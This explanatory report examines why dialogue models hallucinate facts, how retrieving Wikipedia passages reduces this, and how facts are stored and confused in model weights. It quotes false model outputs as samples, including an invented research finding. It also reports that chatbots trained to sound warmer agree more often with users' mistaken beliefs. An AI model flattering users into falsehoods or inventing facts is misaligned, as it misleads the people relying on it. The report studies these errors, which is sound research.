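# Why dialogue models make up facts from memory, and how retrieving Wikipedia passages reduces it

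## Made-up facts in conversation, and the two places a fact can come from

A dialogue model is a language model, a program that generates text, trained to hold a conversation. Such models often produce fluent, confident sentences that contain false claims, which researchers call hallucination. A common remedy is retrieval. Before the model replies, a search component searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, and adds the text it finds to the model's input. Researchers developed retrieval mainly for answering factual questions, and in 2021 a group at Facebook AI Research adapted its most successful form to open-ended conversation.

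*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) begins with a reply from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. The prompt asked about Kyunghyun Cho, a professor of computer science at New York University. GPT-3 described him as a "Korean ex-Go champion turned ML researcher at Google/DeepMind" and credited him with two conference chairs, three awards and a string of well-known inventions. (ML is machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data.) Cho himself told the researchers which statements were false. He does come from South Korea and work on machine learning. Generative adversarial networks and U-Net, both on the list of inventions, exist, but other people invented them. The Go claim may have come from text about Lee Sedol, the Korean champion whom a DeepMind program beat in 2016, but nobody can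 tell from the reply alone.

In a shorter, clearer example from the same work, two people were chatting about Elvis Presley and a trip to Graceland, his home, and one asked which of his songs was the other's favourite. The human answer was "Hounddog". The researchers had BART, a smaller language model from Facebook, generate a reply at the same point, and it named "Love Me Do", with 1999 as the year of release. "Love Me Do" is a real song, but it is the Beatles' first single, from 1962. This is a borrowed fact, meaning something true of one entity (a particular person, place, work or organisation) stated about another that resembles it. Here, both acts are famous and from roughly the same period. The year 1999 is simply wrong. When the researchers supplied BART with Wikipedia passages, it correctly named "Heartbreak Hotel", released in 1956. Across their tests, retrieval cut hallucinated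 replies by over 60%.

Borrowed facts are common enough to matter, though they are probably not most of the errors. *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022) reports a small human evaluation of BART's replies in conversations of the same kind, in which raters judged 24% of the replies non-factual. The category closest to borrowing, confusion of similar knowledge, made up 6.5% of all replies. One of these named the actor Leonardo DiCaprio as the best-known classical composer.

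### Tokens, weights and vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. No step in this procedure checks whether a statement is true. In another of Shuster and colleagues' examples, BART's reply gave 1931 as the birth year of the French footballer Thierry Henry. He was born in 1977, but the sentence is equally good English with either year.

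The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and the version of BART in these experiments has 400 million. Usually, the model is trained by computing probabilities for the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. BART is trained a little differently, to restore text that the researchers have deliberately damaged. A model picks up whatever it can state about Elvis as a by-product of getting better at predicting text about him, without anyone entering facts into the weights one by one.

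Inside the model, tokens take the form of vectors. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. To get the dot product of two vectors of the same length, one multiplies them position by position and adds up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for Elvis is (3, 1, 0), for the Beatles (3, 0, 1) and for Gouda cheese (0, 1, 3). The dot product of Elvis and the Beatles is 3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 9. For Elvis and Gouda it is 3×0 + 1×1 + 0×3 = 1. Vectors with large numbers in the same positions have a large dot product, so the dot product is a rough measure of similarity. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of positions, and training sets their values. Much of a language model's calculation consists of dot products between a vector for the current text and rows of weights. Modern search components also use dot products to match a conversation with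 a document.

### Weights and documents as sources of fact

When a model has only the conversation in front of it, any fact in its reply has to come from the weights. Researchers also call the weights parameters, hence the term parametric memory for the facts that a model can produce with no document to read. In symbols, the model computes

p(next token | conversation so far)

where the bar means "given". Retrieval adds a passage, a short piece of an article, to the input:

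p(next token | conversation so far, passage)

The model uses the same weights with or without a passage, so parametric memory still affects the output when a passage is present. The passage makes some tokens more probable. For example, a sentence about "Heartbreak Hotel" in the input gives the tokens of that title a large advantage over those of "Love Me Do".

The facts BART got wrong were probably in its training text, which included Wikipedia, since Elvis and the Beatles are well known. The problem arose somewhere between the facts appearing in that text and the model being able to produce them at the right moment. Researchers therefore distinguish encoding (the fact is stored in the weights) from recall (the model can produce it when asked).

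A person can read a document, correct it or replace it with a newer one, whereas a model's weights stay as training left them. But documents also go out of date. One of the replies about Thierry Henry that used retrieval called him the current manager of the football club Monaco. He held that job when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made, but had lost it by the time they published.

The Henry reply also shows the difference between two faults that writers on this subject often confuse. A statement can be false, and it can be unsupported, meaning that the given passage does not back it up. The passage supported the claim about Monaco, but the claim was false by the time of publication. In the Elvis conversation, the human speaker added that a grandfather had heard Elvis sing "Hounddog" live in Memphis. No Wikipedia passage supports that, but it may well be true. When Shuster and colleagues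 had people rate replies for hallucination, they asked whether some of the output was factually incorrect, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on. The definition changes the numbers a good deal. *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* reports a hallucination rate of 51% for BART, but 27 of those points are replies that the raters found irrelevant, which leaves 24% with false statements.

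### The Wizard of Wikipedia conversations

The conversations about Elvis and Henry come from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a dataset that became a standard test for knowledgeable dialogue. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) recruited pairs of online workers to chat, with one as the "wizard" and the other as the "apprentice". The wizard's job was to inform the apprentice about a topic, and only the wizard could see Wikipedia text. The apprentice's instructions were to be curious, go into depth and keep the chat fun.

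Each time the apprentice sent a message, a search program looked up the starting topic and the last two messages and showed the wizard about 61 sentences, mostly from the opening paragraphs of articles. The wizard clicked on the sentence that best suited the reply they had in mind, or on an option for using none, which wizards chose 6.2% of the time. They then wrote the reply, under instructions not to parrot the source. In a conversation with a lifeguard, one wizard used a sentence about lifeguard services that also carry out mountain rescues, mentioning this as something they had heard and asking whether it was part of the apprentice's job too.

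The clicks make the dataset valuable because they record the Wikipedia sentence, called the gold knowledge, behind nearly every reply by a wizard. A researcher can give a model the wizard's role and the conversation up to some point, then compare its reply with the sentence that a person found useful there.

The full dataset has 22,311 conversations of about nine turns each, on 1,365 topics including commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Dinan and colleagues set aside two groups of conversations for testing. The seen test has 965 new conversations on 533 topics that also occur in the training conversations. The unseen test has 968 conversations on 58 topics that do not occur there. The name "unseen" is slightly misleading, because the earlier training of a model like BART has usually included Wikipedia text about these topics, though not practice in chatting about them.

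### Why conversation is harder than question answering

A question-answering system responds to a question, usually with a short answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), a review of the field, points out that a knowledgeable conversational partner has to do more than this.

People in conversation often don't ask a question. Dinan and colleagues found that apprentices asked one in only 13.9% of their messages, and that about half of the messages neither asked nor answered anything. In a chat about armadillos, one apprentice remarked that they had never seen one in real life. The wizard replied that the name means "little armored one" in Spanish, but a fact about the animal's range or diet would have fit just as well. In such cases a search component has no definite fact to retrieve, and a grader has no single right answer to compare the reply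 with.

The information a search needs may also be several turns back. The message that BART answered with "Love Me Do" asked which of "his songs" was the favourite, and Elvis's name was in earlier messages. But using the whole conversation as the search query can also retrieve irrelevant passages, because the conversation may have covered other topics, such as Graceland, Tennessee and someone's holiday plans.

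Dialogue models are also expected to be good company. A program asked for its favourite song could truthfully say it has none, but dialogue models learn from human replies, which are full of preferences and personal history. In a chat about e-books, one of Dinan and colleagues' models claimed to have a Kindle. This false claim is fairly harmless, but it shows that the training conversations teach a model to make specific claims without any basis.

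Having facts is not enough to make a model a good conversation partner either. Dinan and colleagues asked people to chat with their models and rate the conversation from 1 to 5. On unseen topics, human partners averaged 4.34. A model that wrote its own replies from Wikipedia sentences averaged 2.93, slightly less than the 3.14 of a model that picked ready-made replies from the training conversations. The messages of the model that wrote its own replies overlapped far more with the Wikipedia article on the topic, but it could not yet work those facts into a chat. In a conversation about showers, it told its partner that "it is required manual transport of both fresh and waste water." A comparable model without any Wikipedia text averaged only 2.54, so the knowledge did not cause the low rating.

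The conflict between charm and accuracy persists in newer systems. Researchers at Oxford trained chatbots to sound warmer and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, evaluated more than 400,000 responses. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that the warm versions made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims, and were around 40% more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

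### Knowledge F1

To measure how much relevant knowledge a reply contains, Shuster and colleagues used a score called Knowledge F1, which counts the words that a model's reply shares with the gold knowledge. It combines two fractions. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reply, and recall (here a term from statistics, unrelated to recall from memory) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the gold knowledge. The score is

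Knowledge F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and runs from 0 to 100. Suppose that the gold knowledge is "The word armadillo means little armoured one in Spanish", which has nine words, and that a model replies "I love them! Armadillo means little armoured one in Spanish." The reply has ten words and shares seven with the gold sentence. Precision is 7/10, recall is 7/9, and the score comes to 73.7. Two other invented replies show what the number can miss.

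| Reply | True? | Shared words | Precision | Recall | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I love them! Armadillo means little armoured one in Spanish. | Yes | 7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 73.7 |
| I love them! Armadillo means little armoured one in Greek. | No | 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 63.2 |
| They live in North, Central and South America. | Yes | 1 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 11.8 |

Changing Spanish to Greek makes the reply false and lowers its score by about ten points. A true, sensible reply that uses a different fact scores 11.8. This second weakness is serious in practice because people and models often choose different facts. Dinan and colleagues' best models picked the same sentence as the human wizard only about a quarter of the time. Many of their other choices were surely poor, but some must have been reasonable.

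A model would reach a Knowledge F1 of 100 by copying out the Wikipedia sentence, which the wizards were told to avoid, so 100 isn't a sensible target either. The wizards' own replies averaged 35.9 on one set of seen topics. Knowledge F1 therefore measures relevant knowledge directly and truth only indirectly. It is useful for comparing averages over many replies but close to useless for judging a single reply. Shuster and colleagues found that the averages roughly tracked their human ratings of knowledge and hallucination, and did so better than ordinary F1, which compares the model's reply with the human's reply instead of with the gold knowledge.

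### How readers respond to fluent errors

Some made-up output has done damage, though a wrong Elvis song does none. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites content that OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper fabricated in transcripts of medical conversations, and an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer.

Readers have little to help them catch such errors. Cho could identify the false parts of the GPT-3 biography because it was about him. Illingworth (2026) describes a similar case from April 2026 in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. He asked Anthropic's assistant Claude to summarise a paper on using poetry to talk about environmental change. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study did not test memory at all, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. Illingworth noticed only because he had written the paper, and he remarks that a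 number like 27% makes a sentence feel as though someone has checked it.

Fluency seems to offset quite a lot of error in how users judge a chatbot. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers, and users rated the two equally highly, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. This suggests that users will not reliably mark a chatbot down for being wrong if it writes well, although the ratings do not measure the harm from acting on bad advice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a similar result from Penn State. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a more conversational chatbot earned more trust even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", but that tools for checking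 the answers could restore some scepticism.

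## How facts are stored in weights, and why similar entities get mixed up

A language model uses the same weights to make statements about Elvis Presley, the Beatles and Gouda cheese. A common explanation is that the weights act as an associative memory, a store that returns one item when given another that belongs with it. Researchers were studying such memories in the early 1970s. This explanation predicts errors like the one in the Elvis conversation, where BART named a Beatles song.

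### A memory made of sums

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) worked out the idea for the transformer, the type of network behind BART, GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital and Paris. A transformer's two main kinds of component are attention, which gathers information from other tokens in the text, and feed-forward networks, which transform the resulting vectors. In one design they analyse, attention picks out the vectors for "France" and "capital" from the surrounding words and adds them together, and the feed-forward network turns the sum into a vector for "Paris".

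The arithmetic is easier to follow with a single relation, so that each subject has only one answer. Each subject then has one vector, its key, and each answer has another, its output direction. All these vectors have length 1. For N facts, the weights form a grid of numbers

W = u₁k₁ᵀ + u₂k₂ᵀ + … + u_N k_Nᵀ

where k₁ is the key of the first subject and u₁ is the output direction of its answer. The product u₁k₁ᵀ is itself a grid, which contains every number in u₁ multiplied by every number in k₁. With vectors of 1,000 positions, W has a million cells, and each fact changes nearly all of them.

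To recall the answer for some subject q, the model multiplies the grid by that subject's key:

W k_q = u₁(k₁ · k_q) + u₂(k₂ · k_q) + … + u_N(k_N · k_q)

The result is a blend of the output directions of all the stored answers. Each answer's weight is its key overlap, the dot product of its subject's key with k_q. A key has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with any key at right angles to it. The right answer therefore has a weight of 1, but the blend also includes some of the answer for every other subject whose key overlaps with k_q. The model then scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of its output direction with the blend, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

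Nichani and colleagues point out that one step of training on a simple objective produces exactly this sum, so a network could plausibly learn something like it on its own.

### When a neighbour's answer wins

Leakage does no harm as long as the right answer still has the highest score. Here is an illustration, with invented numbers, of how it can lose. A memory holds the best-known song of two singers, famous A and obscure B. Training text mentions A's song far more often, so the memory holds A's fact with strength 5 and B's with strength 1:

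W = 5u_A k_Aᵀ + 1u_B k_Bᵀ

The two output directions are at right angles, so neither answer adds to the other's score. When someone asks about B, B's song scores 1 × 1 = 1, and A's song scores 5 times the overlap between the two keys.

| Overlap of the two keys | Score of A's song | Score of B's song | Reply when asked about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | B's song |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 | A tie |
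| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | A's song |

At an overlap of 0.3, the model answers a question about B with A's song, even though B's song is stored in its weights. In the terms of the previous section, the model encoded the fact but failed to recall it. This is called interference, and it happens when one stored fact disturbs the recall of another because their internal representations overlap. Questions about A are still answered correctly at the same overlap, because A's song scores 5 and B's scores 0.3.

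Leakage also adds up when several neighbours have the same answer. Ten singers whose facts have strength 1 and whose keys each overlap with B's by 0.15 would together give their shared answer a score of 1.5. For questions about native language or nationality, where a few answers cover most people, this seems a more likely cause of error than a single famous neighbour. The Elvis reply doesn't fit the two-singer example very well, since Elvis is about as famous as the Beatles.

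A feed-forward network can reduce leakage because it does more than a plain multiplication. In the version that Nichani and colleagues analyse, it in effect raises each overlap to a power. Squaring turns 0.3 into 0.09, which cuts the score of A's song from 1.5 to 0.45, so B's song now scores higher. For A's song to score higher, the overlap would have to be above about 0.45. Raising overlaps to a power nearly removes leakage from distant subjects but leaves much of it from close ones, so the remaining errors should be mostly between similar entities.

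Something like the two-singer example happens in networks that learn from scratch. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on paired groups of artificial statements. The two groups in a pair shared most of their tokens, but each had its own distinguishing tokens and its own answer, and one group was more common than the other. None of the statements was false. When prompted with the rarer group's wording, a trained model often gave the more common group's answer, and it did so more often when the imbalance between the groups was larger.

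Zhang and colleagues also found that errors increased as the part distinguishing a prompt from similar ones became a smaller fraction of the prompt. In their example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un". Only the word "singer" distinguishes this request from many others about famous North Koreans. The increase in errors would be expected if shared words make keys overlap, though the experiment measured outputs and not keys. The experiment does rule out the explanation that models make false statements only because they have read false statements.

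### More facts than dimensions

There would be no leakage if all keys were perpendicular to one another, but a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network of three neurons. The network can represent three features in perpendicular directions, but if it has to represent six, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Researchers use the term superposition for representing more features than a space has dimensions.

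In large spaces superposition is surprisingly cheap. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.03 in size, so an enormous number of directions can be nearly perpendicular. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how many facts a single grid can hold when the keys and output directions are random. For p facts and d dimensions, with d large, the limit is

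p log p = d²/2

With 1,000 dimensions, this comes to roughly 46,500 facts, compared with 1,000 if the keys had to be perpendicular. Letting keys overlap therefore allows a model to store far more facts, but with some leakage between them.

The same calculation shows that the plain sum of products doesn't reach this limit. Right answers have high scores on average, but all scores fluctuate a lot, so a wrong answer sometimes scores highest. Giorlandino and colleagues find that the best possible weights instead raise each right answer's score just above the highest score its competitors are likely to reach. Training can therefore cancel some of the leakage in the two-singer example, at least for facts the model has been trained on thoroughly. In a memory close to its limit, right answers would still score only slightly above their competitors.

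The keys of real entities also aren't random. Hu, Cao and colleagues measured overlaps between the keys of 128 subjects in eleven language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. They first applied a transformation that removes correlations across the whole set of keys. Most overlaps were close to zero, especially in larger models. A few pairs had very high overlaps, and some of these pairs overlapped heavily in several models.

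One such pair was Vladimir Mayakovsky, a Soviet poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, a Soviet dissident. Their overlap was above 0.95 in the first layer of four of the models. The researchers then altered the weights of that layer so that the model would give Mayakovsky's native language as French, and it gave French for Bukovsky too. This is direct evidence that changing a fact about one person can change a fact about another through a shared key. Another pair, Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, had an overlap of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Hu, Cao and colleagues take the overlaps as a sign of related knowledge, but similar spelling may explain much of the overlap in the first layer. The two surnames end in the same letters, the two version numbers end in the same digit, and a network's first layer can do little to identify what a name refers to.

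### New facts that damage old ones

The most thorough test of interference involves fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies fine-tune nearly every model they release, for instance to make it follow instructions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning affects facts that a model could already recall. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion.

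The researchers took questions based on Wikipedia and asked the model each one 20 times, with different sample questions in front. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts left out of the fine-tuning set. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on these rose to 93% as the model got used to the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the fine-tuning set contained only known facts, so the unknown facts were causing the drop. The other two models showed the same pattern.

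Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on old facts to about 2 points. The researchers fine-tuned the model on known facts for one pass and kept a frozen copy. They then continued with the full set, adding a penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned almost as many of the new facts. A penalty on changes to the weights themselves protected the old facts much less well. Training only the attention components kept accuracy on the old facts at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

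Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for why learning one fact can damage another. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may teach a model to guess, the model may be running out of capacity, or new facts may interfere with old ones that have similar representations. To distinguish between them, they invented locations and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from parts of real ones, like "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, in sets of 1,000 to a million.

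Accuracy on existing facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like locations, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every size, including a million. If the model had learned to guess or had run out of room to store facts, both kinds of name should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like location with tokens from identifiers. They measured how similar the model's internal vectors for the invented places were to its vectors for real cities, then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

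| Kind of invented location | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on existing facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The damage increased with the similarity at each step, which supports the theory. But a similarity of 0.45 came with a loss of only 2 points here, while an overlap of 0.45 would do far more damage in the two-singer example. The similarity of whole internal vectors is evidently not the same quantity as the overlap in the formula, so the formula can't be expected to predict error rates from these similarities.

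The theory behind the ranking is the associative memory again. When the model takes a training step on a new fact, the score of any answer y for an old subject changes by approximately

η × [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the size of the training step, u_new is the output direction of the new answer, and ū is the average output direction of the answers the model currently predicts. The last factor is the overlap between the two entities' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. Learning the same thing about Loc_fcfb46ee produces an equally large update but barely raises that score, because its key overlaps very little with Milan's.

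The formula also shows that repeating a fact changes the weights less and less, because the model's prediction ū approaches u_new as it learns the fact. A fact that occurs 100 times as often in the training text therefore doesn't become 100 times as strong.

It is uncertain how much this explains ordinary errors like the Elvis one. Fine-tuning presents the new facts in a block, with the old ones mostly absent, whereas text about Milan recurs throughout a model's original training and can repair the damage. Kaplan and colleagues also count any wrong answer to a previously known question as a loss, whether or not the answer came from a similar entity. They note that the old facts may still be in the weights, with only the model's access to them disrupted. However, the effect also occurs with ordinary training data. When they fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following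 examples, its accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from the peak, and self-distillation reduced that drop to 1.7 points.

### Right subject, wrong attribute

In the associative-memory account, a subject's key is used to look up facts stored in the grid, so the key needn't contain any information about the subject. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that the subject's own vector contains the facts, as a sum of vectors for its attributes. The vector for Elvis would include components for Tupelo, where he was born, Memphis, where he died, and English, his language. In this account, the feed-forward network stores nothing about Elvis in particular. It works as a selector, which takes a question about birthplace and extracts the birthplace component from any person's vector.

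To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. After training, they froze the feed-forward network and invented a new set of facts. They calculated each subject's vector as a sum of its new attributes and put those vectors into the model. Without further training, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which it could not have done if its feed-forward weights had stored the old facts.

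The two accounts predict different mistakes. Ravfogel and colleagues made some of their models too small for the facts they had to learn, and classified the errors. In three models of increasing size, 78% to 84% of the errors gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if a model asked for Elvis's birthplace answered Memphis. By chance, this would happen in 0.37% of errors. Only about 3% gave the right kind of attribute but took it from one of the ten subjects with the most similar vectors, as in the "Love Me Do" reply, though this was still more than ten times the chance rate for that type of error.

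When the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values, as the theory of Nichani and colleagues assumes, errors with the right subject and the wrong attribute fell from 84% to 39%, at a similar accuracy of a little over half. Errors from neighbouring subjects also fell, to 0.5%, because random vectors have almost no close neighbours.

These percentages are poor estimates of what large models do, because the experiment's design makes wrong-attribute errors more likely. All 16 relations draw their answers from the same pool, so any attribute of the subject is a possible answer to any question about it. In Nichani and colleagues' task, each relation has its own separate answers, and a model that has learned the categories won't give a president as a capital city. Real facts lie in between, since a model can easily confuse a birthplace with a place of death but not with a birth year.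 Random facts also don't lead a model to represent two subjects as similar, whereas two American singers of the 1950s have much in common. Confusion between similar subjects therefore probably causes a larger share of the errors about real people than it does in this experiment.

A wrong answer can also look as if it came from a similar entity when the model didn't confuse the two. Nichani and colleagues found that a simplified model went through a stage in training when it had learned the relations but not yet the subjects. At that stage, when asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country. With more training, it learned every fact. A large model may never get past this stage for subjects that rarely appear in its training data. The reply alone doesn't show whether BART gave the Beatles' "Love Me Do" because their key overlaps with Elvis's, or just produced a well-known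 old song.

### Blended papers and shared names

References to scientific papers are useful for studying mix-ups because each one has several parts that anyone can check. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 list five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics without a search engine. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper.

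One of the faulty references was about generative adversarial networks, which GPT-3 had wrongly credited to Kyunghyun Cho. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in the journal *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and listed most of the right authors, the journal of the 2020 article and the year 2023. The main title matches the 2014 paper's. The subtitle matches that of a well-known 2013 survey of another subject by Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues. Bengio is also an author of both Goodfellow papers.

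The 2020 article had over 19,000 citations, so a shortage of training text is an unlikely cause. Niimi suggests that the records of similar papers merged. Similar patterns can merge this way in some associative memories, where the network settles on a blend of several stored items. He offers this as an analogy, not a proof. It is also a single case, and most of the other errors are more simply explained by the model never having properly learned the volume, pages or co-authors.

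Mix-ups should be worst when two entities share a name, because the model has only the context to tell them apart. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Amazon, Jaguar and Boeing. All six could describe both meanings when the prompt specified which one. The researchers then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth, and checked whether the model answered about the right entity.

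On average, the models chose the right meaning of an ambiguous name in 85% of cases. When the right meaning was the one a model favoured less, they chose it in 75% of cases without a hint, and in 85% when the prompt included a word such as "person" or "company". One model, asked for the gender of "Amazon", replied that Amazon is a company and has no gender. None of the models took "Boeing" to mean the founder when asked for a date of birth. The favoured meaning was usually the one with the more popular Wikipedia page, which fits the idea that a strongly stored fact can override a weaker one.

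### From toy models to large ones

The mathematics in this section describes networks with one or two layers that store random facts, whereas today's models have dozens of layers and the facts they store are not random. Nichani and colleagues leave open how far larger models use similar memories. The fine-tuning experiments and the measurements of key overlap are closer to practice, but their largest model has 13 billion weights.

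Some evidence suggests that real models contain the structure the geometric account predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues took a subject's internal vector from each of five open models, the largest with about 14 billion weights, and tested whether a simple linear formula could turn it into the output direction of the right answer. In the three models they tested on Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the formula's first choice was right 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. This shows that the vector contains the attributes, but not that the model uses them as the theory describes.

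The signal was weaker in the input vectors and strongest well over halfway through the network, so a subject's vector seems to acquire many of its attributes as it passes through the layers. An associative memory in the earlier layers could supply these attributes, and a selector in the later layers could pick one. If so, each account describes part of the same process, and both kinds of mix-up should occur.

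Outsiders can study only the answers of the largest commercial models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on pairs of similar scientists. Each of the 2,925 questions gave a description that fit both scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them, and the model had to choose between the two. They ran each model in two settings that differ in thinking, the text a model generates before its answer. When the choices were given only as names, the models were wrong in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

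The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. For between 36% and 80% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both of these questions correctly. In these cases, it could recall each fact from its weights separately but still picked the wrong person when asked to choose between the two.

In every setting, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, contrary to what the two-singer example suggests. This may be because models store more facts about famous people, including the fact that rules them out. Hu, Tong and colleagues suspect that particular associations, such as the one between a scientist and a prize or an institution, lead the model to the wrong name.

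They then repeated the test with a written profile of both scientists in the prompt. Six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

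## Why rare facts fail first

In the two-singer example, the model passed over the obscure singer's song because its training text mentioned that song less often. In 2022, two groups of researchers tested whether frequency matters for facts in general, and both found that models are more accurate on facts that people have written or read about more.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, got 25% of questions right when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough to answer the question.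 To test whether frequency was the cause, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the test questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had originally had many documents, but hardly changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

Questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder than others. People who had the background text in front of them did best on these questions, and so did models given the right paragraph.

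In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) generated 14,000 questions from Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, and measured the popularity of each question's subject by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a late version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did much better only on questions about popular subjects. Giving the models a single retrieved Wikipedia paragraph helped most with the rare subjects, and with this help a model with 2.7 billion weights beat GPT-3 working from memory. Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer to 17% of the questions, but it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 10%, usually because the paragraph didn't contain the answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore tried retrieving only for subjects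 below a popularity threshold, which raised GPT-3's best accuracy by about 5 points, to 46.5%.

The two groups disagree somewhat about the effect of model size. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts did rise steadily, but slowly, with the logarithm of model size. By extending the trend for BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match human accuracy, although they give 10¹⁵ in their introduction. An extrapolation over that many powers of ten is a poor forecast, but it does show how little the models of 2022 gained on rare facts from being larger.

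### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker looked up the 8,913 references that the models produced and compared their titles, authors, years and other details with real records. The researchers multiplied this score by a score for relevance to get a quality between 0 and 1, and fitted

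quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens again close to 1. The formula gives these values for three sizes of model:

| Weights | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
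|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By this formula, a model ten times larger can score the same on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many works. But the number of works also varies enormously between topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested with a known size, has 1.6 trillion weights and scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, though the rounded coefficients above give closer to 33 trillion.

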